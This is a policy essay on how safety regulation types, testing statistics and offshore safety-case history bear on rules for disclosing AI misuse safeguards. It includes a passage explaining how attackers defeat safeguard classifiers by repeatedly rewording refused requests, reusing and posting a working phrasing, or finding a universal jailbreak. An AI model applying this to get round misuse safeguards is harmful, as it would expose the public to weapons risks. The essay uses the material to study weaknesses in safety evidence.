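# Performance-based and prescriptive regulation, and what they teach about AI disclosure rules

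## Four kinds of safety rule and where disclosure duties fit

Companies that train advanced AI models also build mitigations, measures meant to reduce the models' risks. A developer might train a model to refuse certain requests, or filter what users type. Should the law require developers to describe how they built these measures, or only to report that they addressed the risks?

Safety regulators faced versions of this question long before AI. Governments regulate offshore drilling, aircraft and pollution through binding commands to companies, and these commands differ in how much they leave to the company's judgement. A regulator can specify the precaution, set a result and let engineers decide how to reach it, or order the company to study its own hazards and make a plan. Each approach gives the regulator different documents to read, and those documents can mislead in different ways.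 Comparing the approaches requires consistent terms, which the field mostly lacks.

### The National Academies framework

The most useful attempt to classify safety rules comes from the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering. The federal pipeline regulator sponsored their study to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" safety rules. The resulting report, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), concluded that people used both labels too inconsistently for the comparison to mean much, and it sorted rules by two other questions.

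One question is whether a rule requires a means or an end. A means is an action or a piece of technology, such as keeping certain records or fitting a particular valve. An end is an outcome that the company must reach or avoid, by any method it chooses. The other question is how much of the problem the rule covers. The committee calls a rule "micro" if it targets one cause or pathway that can lead to harm, and "macro" if it directs the company's attention to the whole problem. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of rule.

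| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Prescriptive: install a particular type of valve | Performance-based: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level |
| **Macro** | Management-based: set up and run a safety management programme | General duty: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

Micro rules are more common because regulators tend to break a large problem into parts and write a rule for each. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the study's second chapter, gives the example of American car safety, which has separate standards for lighting, braking, stability and occupant protection. The agency that sets these standards regulates fuel economy differently, by setting an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and letting the manufacturer decide what to do about weight, engines and aerodynamics. The committee counts this as macro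 because it treats fuel economy as the goal. Someone who saw a stable climate as the goal could fairly call the same rule micro, so the label depends on how one states the problem.

Unlike the other three kinds of rule, the general duty gives a company no instructions in advance. It works through the penalties and lawsuits that follow a failure, and through any precautions the company takes to avoid them.

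The distinction between means and ends is also less clear in practice. In *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) give the textbook contrast: an emission limit for cars is a performance standard, and an order to fit a specific type of catalytic converter is a design standard. But they also quote an American court that saw little difference between requiring that drivers can see in the dark and requiring that cars have lights, though they respond that infrared may one day do the job more cheaply. In a talk, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, committee member Coglianese (2019) made the general point that when there is only one way to reach the required end, an ends-based rule gives a company no more freedom than a means-based one.

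### Two meanings of "performance-based"

Most of the confusion comes from the label "performance-based", which traditionally describes a rule that sets an outcome and leaves the method open. Some regulators also use it for a rule that makes companies run a management system. *Performance-Based Safety Regulation*, the National Academies' project page for the study, gives both definitions. The pipeline regulator, for example, calls its "integrity management" rules performance-based, though they require a programme for finding, ranking and repairing defects in pipes.

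The committee placed the common label "performance-based" in two cells of its grid, but "safety case regulation" in only one, with the management-based rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard and applies it to the misuse of AI models.

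The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* suggests that people may call safety case rules performance-based because the rules are flexible. Under a management-based rule such as a safety case rule, a company chooses its own controls, much as it would under an emission limit. But the company must typically analyse its risks, evaluate controls, write a plan, train its staff and review the plan at intervals, and it may not substitute other activities for these. It does not have to show that accidents fell as a result, which would be nearly impossible for rare disasters.

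The two meanings of "performance-based" lead to quite different AI laws. A performance-based rule in the strict sense might cap the share of dangerous requests that a model answers in a fixed test. A safety case rule would have the developer argue that its model is safe enough, without setting a cap. The terms are clearer if "prescriptive" refers only to rules that require a particular action, design or technology, "performance-based" to those that set a measurable result, and "management-based" to those that make a company analyse, control and review its own risks.

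The grid does not rank these options. The committee complained that claims about which type works best were too often anecdotal and that systematic research was lacking. People have still taken sides on AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for management-based rules and against fixed prescriptions, which they think are unrealistic for the technology.

### Why disclose, and how much

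The committee treats a duty to report as a means, because reporting is an action, and then classifies it by purpose rather than giving disclosure duties their own category. If the aim is to inform outsiders, such as consumers, the duty is micro-means. If the aim is to make the company notice its own part in a problem and act on it, the duty is macro-means and belongs with the management-based rules. Other people can help bring this about, as when a factory publishes its pollution figures and neighbours who read them complain to its managers.

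The purpose of a disclosure duty determines what counts as failure. A duty meant to inform outsiders fails if they cannot understand or compare the disclosures, even if the company learned a lot from writing them. When the purpose is to make a company examine its own practices, the duty can work with very few readers, but not if a lawyer drafts the document without talking to the engineers. A duty to describe AI mitigations could serve either purpose.

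How much a developer must disclose is a separate matter, and most of what a law might require falls into four levels. *Statement disclosure* means saying that the developer addressed a risk, without giving any measurement. *Result disclosure* means reporting how well a mitigation performed in a stated test. *Argument disclosure* means explaining why the evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Method disclosure* means describing how the developer built, trained, tested and changed the mitigation.

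The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recommends something close to all four. Under its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, developers should state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and justify the conclusion that all this is sufficient. The institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that developers need not share everything with every party.

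### One classifier at four levels

In this example, a developer uses a classifier to block requests for help with biological weapons. Such a classifier is an AI model, usually a small one, that scores each request and rejects those it rates as dangerous before the main model can answer. The developer and all figures in the example are invented.

At the statement level, the developer publishes one sentence saying that it has assessed the risk that its model could help someone make a biological weapon and has put appropriate safeguards in place. The same sentence could describe an excellent classifier or a list of banned words.

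For result disclosure, the developer reports that the classifier blocked 9,850 of 10,000 dangerous test requests, or 98.5 per cent, and wrongly blocked 40 of 20,000 ordinary biology questions. It adds that 20 hired testers spent 1,200 hours trying to get past the classifier and succeeded with 30 requests. Readers can compare these figures with other developers' results if everyone ran the same test. If a user keeps rewording a blocked request, and each version has an independent 1.5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 46 attempts is 1 − 0.985⁴⁶, or about one half. Real attempts would not be independent, and the company might ban the account long before the forty-sixth, so the blocking rate alone is not enough to work out such a user's actual chance of success.

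*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could argue from test results that a hypothetical AI assistant adds little enough risk to deploy. Hired attackers try to get harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long they take. It then estimates how long an attack would take a novice with and without the assistant, and how much time novices are willing to spend. From these it estimates the added risk. If the estimate stays below a threshold, the developer may deploy the assistant, and it keeps testing afterwards so that it can respond before the risk exceeds the threshold.

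A much cruder version of the argument is enough for the invented classifier. Its testers needed 40 hours for each successful request. If a novice would need 25 such answers, getting them would take 1,000 hours. If those answers would save the novice only 600 hours of work, the model is not worth attacking. Clymer and colleagues list the claims that must hold for this argument to work, including that the testers are on average more competent than the novices they stand in for, and that the test requests represent what a real attacker would ask. The 1,000-hour figure also assumes that every answer takes another 40 hours. A universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on any request, could bring the total closer to 40 hours.

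With method disclosure, the developer describes the classifier itself. It trained a small language model on 60,000 example requests, all in English and most written by another AI model. Staff chose the blocking threshold in March and ran the 10,000-request test. In June they loosened the threshold after university biologists complained about refusals, but did not rerun the test. The 98.5 per cent figure was correct when the developer measured it, but it applies to a threshold the company no longer uses. Nobody could have learned this from the other three disclosures.

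Something similar happens with real figures. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) introduces BioSafe-Guard, a classifier meant to catch requests for toxin designs. With the classifier, the paper's risk measure, FHR, falls to 0.5 per cent or less across 32 models. The classifier also scores 0.992 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The researchers built it by fine-tuning a biomedical language model on 300 toxin-design prompts and 300 harmless protein-design prompts, all drawn from one protein database. They tested it on each fifth of the prompts after training it on the rest, so the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts. The F1 score is therefore good evidence of how the classifier handles requests of that type, but weak evidence of how it would handle, say, a question on growing a virus. Because the researchers published their method, both careful readers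 and attackers can work this out.

Meeting one of the four levels does not guarantee meeting the others. A developer could publish every detail of its method without arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. But such arguments tend to depend on the method. One claim in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues is that the safeguards in the test are a conservative stand-in for those in use. An outsider who knows nothing about how either set works has to take that claim on trust.

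### Describing a method and requiring it

A method disclosure rule requires a developer to describe its methods but does not require it to use any particular one. A developer with no classifier can comply by saying so and describing what it does instead, whereas a prescriptive rule that required classifiers would make it build one.

American environmental law has drawn this line for decades. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a planned ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. Before issuing a permit, the Forest Service had to publish a study of the environmental effects. The study discussed ways to reduce them, including limits on wood stoves and fireplaces in the valley below. An appeals court held that the law also required the Service to mitigate the damage and to include a detailed plan for doing so in the study. The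 Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It saw a "fundamental distinction" between discussing mitigation in enough detail to evaluate the consequences fairly and having to adopt a complete plan. The Service still had to provide a reasonably complete discussion of mitigation, even of measures that only the county could impose, such as the stove limits. The statute binds federal agencies and not companies, but anyone drafting a disclosure rule for AI could draw the same line.

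Requiring companies to describe a practice can still change the practice, particularly when the rule specifies in detail what to describe. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which decides what listed companies must report to investors, faced this problem when it required them to describe how they handle cybersecurity risk. The draft rule listed topics to cover, among them the prevention and detection of attacks, recovery plans, and changes made after earlier incidents. Critics objected that companies would model their security policies on the list and that the details would help hackers, according to the final rule, *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (Federal Register, 2023). The SEC dropped those three topics and asked for a description of the company's "processes, if any". It wrote that the purpose was "to inform investors, not to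 influence" how companies manage the risk.

Commissioner Peirce (2023) doubted that the rule's effect would match its purpose. In her dissent, *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, she wrote that even the shortened rule looked like a compliance checklist and might push companies to spend money on conforming to one another's disclosed practices. The best evidence in the dissent comes from a comment letter that summarises research by Musaib Ashraf. He found that after the SEC issued guidance on cyber risk disclosure in 2011, companies' risk descriptions became less distinctive and closer to the wording of the guidance. This does not show whether companies also changed how they defended their networks. But the 2011 text was only guidance, so a binding template would probably affect the wording at least as much, and it might also affect practice if readers treat an empty box as a fault.

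The effect of an AI disclosure rule therefore depends heavily on the wording of the form. If the form has a box headed "input classifier", a developer that relies on some other safeguard has to explain why it has no classifier, and may find it easier to build a mediocre one. Asking developers to describe whichever mitigations they rely on puts less pressure on their engineering, but their answers will be harder to compare.

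## What a regulator must be able to measure and know

Which kind of rule suits a problem depends largely on what the regulator can find out. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, assume that firms usually know better than the government how to reduce the harm they cause, but have little reason to spend money on it or to share what they know. How a regulator can best use that knowledge depends on the cost of measuring the outcome, or something that tracks it closely. It also depends on how alike the firms are, meaning that they run similar operations and that their technology changes little over time.

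| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms differ, or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome cheap to measure** | Performance-based or prescriptive | Performance-based |
| **Outcome costly to measure** | Prescriptive | Management-based |

A prescriptive rule can work when firms are similar, because the regulator has to find a good method only once. If the regulator can also measure the outcome cheaply, Coglianese and Lazer expect a performance-based rule to cost less overall, since each firm can look for the cheapest way to comply. The case for management-based rules is strongest when the regulator can neither measure the outcome nor choose one method for all firms.

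American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses ("poke and sniff"), which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to list the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where it could control them, set a limit at each point, and record what it did when something exceeded the limit. The plant chooses the limits, and inspectors can read its plan and records and take their own samples.

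The table shows only where a management-based rule might work. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans unless the regulator can make them take the public goal seriously. A Massachusetts law they describe requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to follow the plan or make it public.

AI does not fit neatly into one cell of the table. A regulator can easily measure how often a model answers a fixed list of forbidden questions, but not how many attacks a safeguard has prevented. The leading developers may use similar methods in any given year, but those methods change quickly. For rare and severe harms, the table therefore points to management-based rules.

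### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand set performance-based rules for an outcome that was hard to check in time. It replaced its prescriptive building rules with the Building Act 1991 and a performance-based code, in force from January 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the aim was more innovation and efficiency. Such a code can require a wall to keep water out and leave the choice of materials to the builder. But the wall is dry when the inspector signs off the house, and rot inside it may take years to show. By then, other builders may have copied the design.

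Builders in New Zealand put up 89,000 leaky homes between 1992 and 2002, a quarter of all new homes, according to the trade magazine *Building*. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* gives repair estimates from NZ$11.3 billion, about 6 per cent of the country's annual GDP, to NZ$33 billion.

*Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* describes weaknesses in the checks that might have caught the problem earlier. Councils applied the code separately, with weak feedback about what was going wrong, and insurance and lawsuits did a poor job of identifying and pricing the main causes of leaks.

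People disagree about whether the type of rule was to blame. In *Weathertight buildings*, Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) question earlier reviews that attributed the failure to the performance-based law. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the government replaced the old regime in 2004 with one that was more conservative but still performance-based. Both sides could accept that a required result protects nobody until someone can tell whether a particular building achieves it.

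### When a detailed rule is worth writing

Even if a regulator could work out exactly what firms should do, writing it all down might not be worth the cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats this as a question of when a law gets its content. Lawmakers decide the content of a "rule" before anyone acts, while an official or a court decides the content of a "standard" afterwards, when judging what somebody did.

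Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards is different from the one between prescriptive and performance-based regulation. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, give the example of plants growing beside a railway. A regulator can require the railway to stop the plants becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both requirements are performance-based because they specify a result, but only the three-foot requirement is a rule in Kaplow's sense.

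The three-foot rule costs more to write, because somebody has to study fires and sight lines before choosing the distance, but less to apply, because an inspector needs only a tape measure and the railway knows in advance whether it complies. If the extra writing cost is F and the saving per case is s, the rule pays for itself once the number of cases exceeds F/s. For example, if the study costs $2 million and the rule saves $500 per inspection by avoiding arguments over compliance, it breaks even at 4,000 inspections, which a national rail network could reach fairly quickly.

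Now suppose a regulator spends the same $2 million on a detailed rule for building AI safeguards. Reviewing a model is much harder than inspecting a hedge, so suppose the rule saves $50,000 per review and breaks even after 40 reviews. Five developers releasing four models a year each would reach that number in two years. But if methods change every year, the regulator has to rewrite the rule after 20 reviews, when it has saved $1 million of the $2 million it cost.

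These figures are invented, and the answer reverses if each review saves more than $100,000, which is possible when a review takes a team of experts several weeks. So a small number of developers does not decide the answer on its own. How long the rule lasts is just as important. A duty to describe methods has an advantage over a duty to use particular ones, because "Describe how you tested the safeguard" can still make sense after the safeguard has changed completely. The regulator can then spread the cost of writing the rule over more cases.

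### How much testing a rare failure requires

Performance-based rules need a measurement, and for rare disasters there may be nothing to measure yet. Coglianese and colleagues point out that the regulator must then rely on a prediction. If the regulator also prescribes how firms make the prediction, for example by approving their computer models, firms lose much of the freedom that a performance-based rule offers.

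Testing can supply part of the prediction, and simple probability shows how much. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent and representative of real use. The chance of getting through n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that would have given a clean result only 5 per cent of the time:

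(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. After a hundred trials with no failures, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent.

Civil aircraft systems are required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Counting each hour as a trial, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate this, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that only just met the requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet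 of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked through a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running 10,000 copies of the system at once could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

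Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total test time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. At the 130th failure, it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

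If 10,000 attempts to get past an AI safeguard all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.03 per cent, or about one in 3,300. If users send a million dangerous requests a year, up to 300 could still get through. That is probably acceptable when the requests are for insults, but probably not when they concern nerve agents.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers because they can automate their attempts. Three million clean attempts would lower the bound to one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheaper computing has made very long software tests feasible. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the answers are marked correctly. They also argue that the numerical limit depends on the system and on what evidence people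 can collect about it, so no single limit applies to all software.

### Attackers do not sample at random

The 3/n formula holds only if the trials resemble real use. That is hard to arrange even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and reliably predict its failure rate in another. Safeguards against misuse are harder still to test realistically, because some users are trying to make them fail.

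Suppose that one phrasing in a million defeats a safeguard. A test of 10,000 random phrasings would miss it about 99 times in 100, and the developer could correctly report a failure rate below 0.03 per cent for random phrasings. But an attacker can read each refusal, change the wording, and keep going until something works. The attacker can then reuse that phrasing every time, and may post it online. Among people who have seen the post, the failure rate could be close to 100 per cent, even though the safeguard has not changed.

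The trials may not be independent either. If testers think of 20 tricks and have a program reword each one 500 times, they have made 10,000 attempts. But if the rewordings of a trick tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 20 trials, for which the upper bound is about 14 per cent. A regulator can't see this from a report that gives only the total, even if nobody meant to cheat.

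It is better to hire skilled people to attack the safeguard, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, because they search for weaknesses much as a real attacker would. But the number of hours they need for each success shows how much effort an attack takes, not how often the safeguard fails, and a new trick can make that number obsolete within a day.

### What evidence about methods can add

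If testing cannot establish that a failure is rare enough, most of the confidence has to come from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts with no opinion and watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, the observer must have already more or less believed it would run that long. Good grounds for that belief might include a simple design, a close resemblance to older systems that worked, or knowledge of how engineers built and checked this one. A description of methods is therefore more useful to a regulator that cannot measure the outcome than to one that can.

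A good process does not prove that the product is safe. A National Academies report on dependable software warns that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. They think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. Combining a good record with a clean test helps, but not dramatically.

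The recommended methods also may not work. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the practices in software safety standards, including those for aviation, improve the odds of success. A regulator that approved an AI safeguard because its developer had followed a respectable procedure would be making a similar assumption, that following the procedure makes the safeguard more likely to work.

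This is a good argument against accepting a description of methods in place of test results, but a weaker one against asking for both, because the method can show that a result means less than it seems to. In the invented classifier example, a reader can spot the loosened threshold without holding any view on the value of good process. A reader who knows that 10,000 attempts came from 20 tricks can also discount the total. Such details are more useful for finding weaknesses in a safety claim than for proving it.

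Comparing descriptions of methods with later failures could also help regulators learn which methods work. Littlewood and Strigini regret that software engineers have mostly not kept the records this requires. For instance, nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turns out to be false. They want the field to counter "market-driven incentives to secrecy", and they worry that compliance-based schemes give people little reason to learn. Similarly, the National Academies suggest that regulators of high-hazard industries can use near misses to see whether their rules are having an effect, even though near misses may not track major accidents closely enough to serve as enforceable targets.

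Even with all this evidence, a regulator may be unable to tell whether a system meets a very strict requirement. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that the honest options are then to keep the system out of use, deploy it while admitting that confidence is limited, or loosen the requirement. They regarded loosening the requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which people should make openly instead of overstating the technical evidence to justify it.

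## Offshore safety cases and how they turn into paperwork

British law has required a safety case for every offshore oil and gas installation since 1993. In it, the company that runs the installation must argue that it has identified and controlled the major hazards, and it may not operate the installation until a regulator accepts the argument. The regime is therefore a long test of argument disclosure in a dangerous industry, although companies disclose their arguments to the regulator and not to the public.

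### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, and killed 167 people. The Department of Energy, which both promoted and policed the oil industry, had inspected the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988. Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, quotes Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, as calling the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". They had missed faults that were easy to find. Cullen blamed this partly on understaffing and poor guidance, but he also doubted that the government could ever learn from inspections of this type how well a company managed safety.

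Cullen's report of 12 November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them immediately, according to Barrell (1992). Responsibility for offshore safety moved to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in general and had no stake in oil production.

Bud's Offshore Energy quotes Cullen's complaints that the old prescriptive rules imposed solutions rather than objectives, lagged behind technology, and encouraged companies to put compliance ahead of wider safety. But Cullen still recommended prescriptive rules as well as ones that set objectives, as Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea installations for HSE in the 1990s, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Wilkinson also explains why prescription alone could not have worked. The US Navy can write detailed rules for its nuclear submarines because it runs a few classes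 of similar boats. North Sea installations range from drilling rigs to floating production ships, many companies run them, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules for this situation.

### The regime step by step

The company first identifies anything that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak, a ship collision or a structural failure, and estimates the risk. HSE's guidance gives one in 1,000 per year as the usual maximum tolerable risk of death for an individual worker. Someone who faced that risk for 30 years would have about a 3 per cent chance of being killed.

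The company must keep risk below the maximum and also reduce it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing wall of waste. The court held that an employer should weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

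Suppose a fire wall costs £2 million and would prevent an expected 0.5 deaths over the life of a platform. HSE's guidance valued a life at £1 million, so the benefit is £0.5 million and the wall fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. But Steinzor reports that the guidance generally allowed for gross disproportion by multiplying the value of a life by six. The company would then have to spend up to £3 million, so it must build the wall.

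Companies rarely settle the matter this way now. *Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) says that HSE has moved away from such calculations and relies more on whether a company follows current good practice. This standard has the advantage of changing as practice improves. Following good practice is not a complete defence, since a court can still find that a safer method was reasonably practicable.

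The company then decides which equipment prevents a fault from becoming a disaster. These are its "safety-critical elements", and each should have a performance standard, such as the maximum time a valve may take to close. The safety case sets out the hazards, the controls and the management system that keeps the controls working. Its many topics include training, contractors, emergency shutdown and evacuation. Steinzor cites a consultant's estimate that the safety case for a medium-sized production platform runs to between 390 and 610 pages.

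HSE's specialists read the case and send "issue notes" about anything that worries them. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), they had sent 588 notes in the top two grades by March 1995, including 13 on matters that companies had to resolve before HSE would accept their cases. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. Another withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig for work in British waters.

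Most notes had smaller effects. In a limited sample of cases, about 10 per cent of notes led to engineering changes or significant changes in management. Another 45 per cent led to a clearer explanation in the case, and 45 per cent to extra information. HSE argues that these figures understate the effect of its scrutiny because companies fix problems before submitting a case, knowing that an expert will examine it. That is plausible, but HSE could not measure this effect.

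Once a safety case is accepted, independent verifiers examine the installation's safety-critical equipment, under a scheme that replaced an older certificate of fitness. An HSE-funded comparison of the two schemes' costs and benefits could not separate the effect of verification from everything else that had changed, so it relied on interviews instead. HSE also uses the safety case to draw up an inspection plan for each installation. Hopkins thinks inspectors should test the promises in the case, for example by checking that a valve it relies on works.

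The company has to revise the case when circumstances change and review it at least every five years, or every three before 2005. Steinzor adds that the 2005 rules let an accepted case last for the life of an installation without the company resubmitting it for approval.

Workers are supposed to take part throughout. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers for the 1995 evaluation, 72 per cent felt more confident about the control of risks because every installation would need an accepted case. But more than a fifth believed that HSE wrote the cases, and 19 per cent of the workers' safety representatives seemed unaware that managers had a duty to consult them.

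### Norway and the United States

Norway also sets goals and lets companies choose their methods, but it does not make them submit a safety case for acceptance. An operator applies for consent before major steps such as starting production, and stays responsible for its own controls while the regulator supervises. According to the National Academies, offshore workers in both Norway and Britain have formal roles in developing and reviewing safety rules, whereas American offshore workers are not unionised. Their committee compared the regimes but did not try to judge which was safer.

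Before 2010 the United States relied mainly on prescriptive rules for its rigs and platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. Inspectors were few and mostly checked hardware. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) reports one inspector for every 56 installations, compared with one for every three in Britain. The prescriptive system produced paperwork too. BP's spill plan for the Gulf discussed the effects of a spill on walruses, which do not live there, and its list of experts to call included a consultant who had died.

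In April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. A presidential commission recommended something similar to the North Sea safety case. What the regulator actually adopted was an industry standard for safety and environmental management systems, known as SEMS, under which companies analyse their hazards and plan controls. Hopkins compares this with five features that he considers necessary to a working safety case regime:

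- a framework for identifying and managing hazards
- participation by the workforce
- a duty to make the case to a regulator, which can reject it
- a competent, independent and well-funded regulator
- a general duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable

By his count, the United States had the first two. Companies did not need government approval of their hazard plans before starting work. The regulator's director even called the small number of government audits a merit, arguing that companies would rely on officials if officials did the checking.

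The missing general duty can make it harder to hold a company to account for neglecting safety equipment. *The Need for a General Duty of Care* (Hopkins, 2015) explains that American workplace law requires employers to remove recognised hazards that are "likely" to cause death or serious harm. An oil platform has several layers of protection, so an accident can remain unlikely even after the company has let one layer decay. An inspector who finds a neglected shutdown device may therefore struggle to show a breach. Under ALARP, the inspector would only have to show that maintaining the device was reasonably practicable.

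Without such a duty, companies and regulators tend to argue about whether a particular rule applies. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the American workplace regulator wanted the company to bring its existing relief valves up to an industry standard. BP's lawyers replied that the standard was only a recommendation, and that most American refineries did not meet it either.

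### What happened to accidents

The most encouraging figures come from HSE's 1995 evaluation, which compared risk before and after planned improvements in 13 safety cases that had enough data. Expected deaths across the 13 installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70 per cent. On one platform dating from 1978, an individual's estimated annual risk of death fell from 3.9 in 1,000 to 0.83 in 1,000.

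These are predictions by the companies and their contractors. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction, so the average is a poor guide to newer ones. HSE also acknowledged that other laws, new technology and the industry's own response to Piper Alpha had probably contributed. For example, the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that by November 1991, well before anyone had to submit a safety case, companies had checked the position of 400 emergency shutdown valves and moved 150 of them.

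Supporters also point out that Britain went more than two decades after Piper Alpha without another disaster on that scale. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If such a disaster would have happened once every 25 years on average without safety cases, there would still have been about a 55 per cent chance of none in the 15 years after the regime came fully into force in late 1995.

Minor accidents are common enough to count, but the counts are inconclusive. Steinzor compares voluntary, unaudited figures from drilling contractors for 2007 to 2009. European waters had about 1.6 injuries causing lost work time per million hours worked, against 1.0 in American waters. Counting all recorded injuries reverses the order, with 4.8 in Europe and 5.8 in America. American companies recorded many more cases of workers staying on restricted duties, so part of the difference may come from whether injured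 workers go home or do light work. The European figures also cover countries other than Britain.

The number of slips and falls is poor evidence about the risk of explosions. Offshore Technology reports that major injuries in the British industry fell from 75 in 1998/9 to 45 in 2007/8, while HSE grew more worried about large accidents. Hopkins cites a 2006 study of Britain's similar rules for onshore chemical sites, which found no direct evidence that they had reduced the risk of major accidents. The researchers had not expected to find any, because such accidents are so rare.

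There is better evidence that writing a case makes companies examine their operations. A 2003 literature review, quoted by Wilkinson, found that some organisations had never before done so in such a structured way. Managers in the 1995 survey reported much the same, although they also complained about bureaucracy. By the end of 1995, companies had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with the safety case rules.

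### What inspectors found behind the accepted cases

Between 2004 and 2007 HSE checked whether the equipment that safety cases depend on was in working order. The inspection programme, Key Programme 3 (KP3), covered nearly 100 installations, about 40 per cent of the total according to UKOPA (2025). According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, teams of three inspectors, usually including two technical specialists, gave each topic a traffic-light grade. Red meant that HSE was considering enforcement, amber meant that the company would get a letter, and green meant that inspectors had found no deterioration.

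The plant was in poor physical condition at more than half of the installations. Some of the worst results were for the ventilation system of the "temporary refuge", where the crew shelters during a fire. The system has to seal the refuge against smoke and gas, but it failed to some degree in 64 per cent of tests. The Piper Alpha disaster had already drawn attention to this equipment.

Powell (2008), writing as head of HSE's offshore division, reports in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* that companies were controlling the main structures and the main barriers against oil and gas leaks reasonably well. They had more trouble with valves, maintenance and testing. Low oil prices in the 1990s had led companies to cut staff and maintenance, and some had never recovered.

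Powell found several weaknesses in the link between the documents and the equipment. Some performance standards were so general that nobody could test whether the equipment met them. One company used the same standard on all its installations even though the systems differed. Many safety cases described above-average management and continuous improvement, but few companies had formal arrangements to achieve this. Audits often checked only that staff had followed procedures. Offshore workers did not understand how the safety case related to the equipment in their care, so a technician could postpone a job without realising that the case relied on it.

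KP3 showed that an accepted safety case was poor evidence of working equipment, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the installations would have been worse without safety cases. It also found that mobile drilling rigs were generally in better condition than fixed platforms. Powell suggests this is because the rigs are simpler, they have a resale value, and the oil companies that hire them audit them extensively before and during the contract. Those companies have their own money at stake and can refuse to hire a bad rig.

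The programme led the government to order a review of progress in 2008. By July 2009 the industry had made good progress on the condition of its plant but had more to do, according to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009).

### Steinzor's objections and Hopkins's defence

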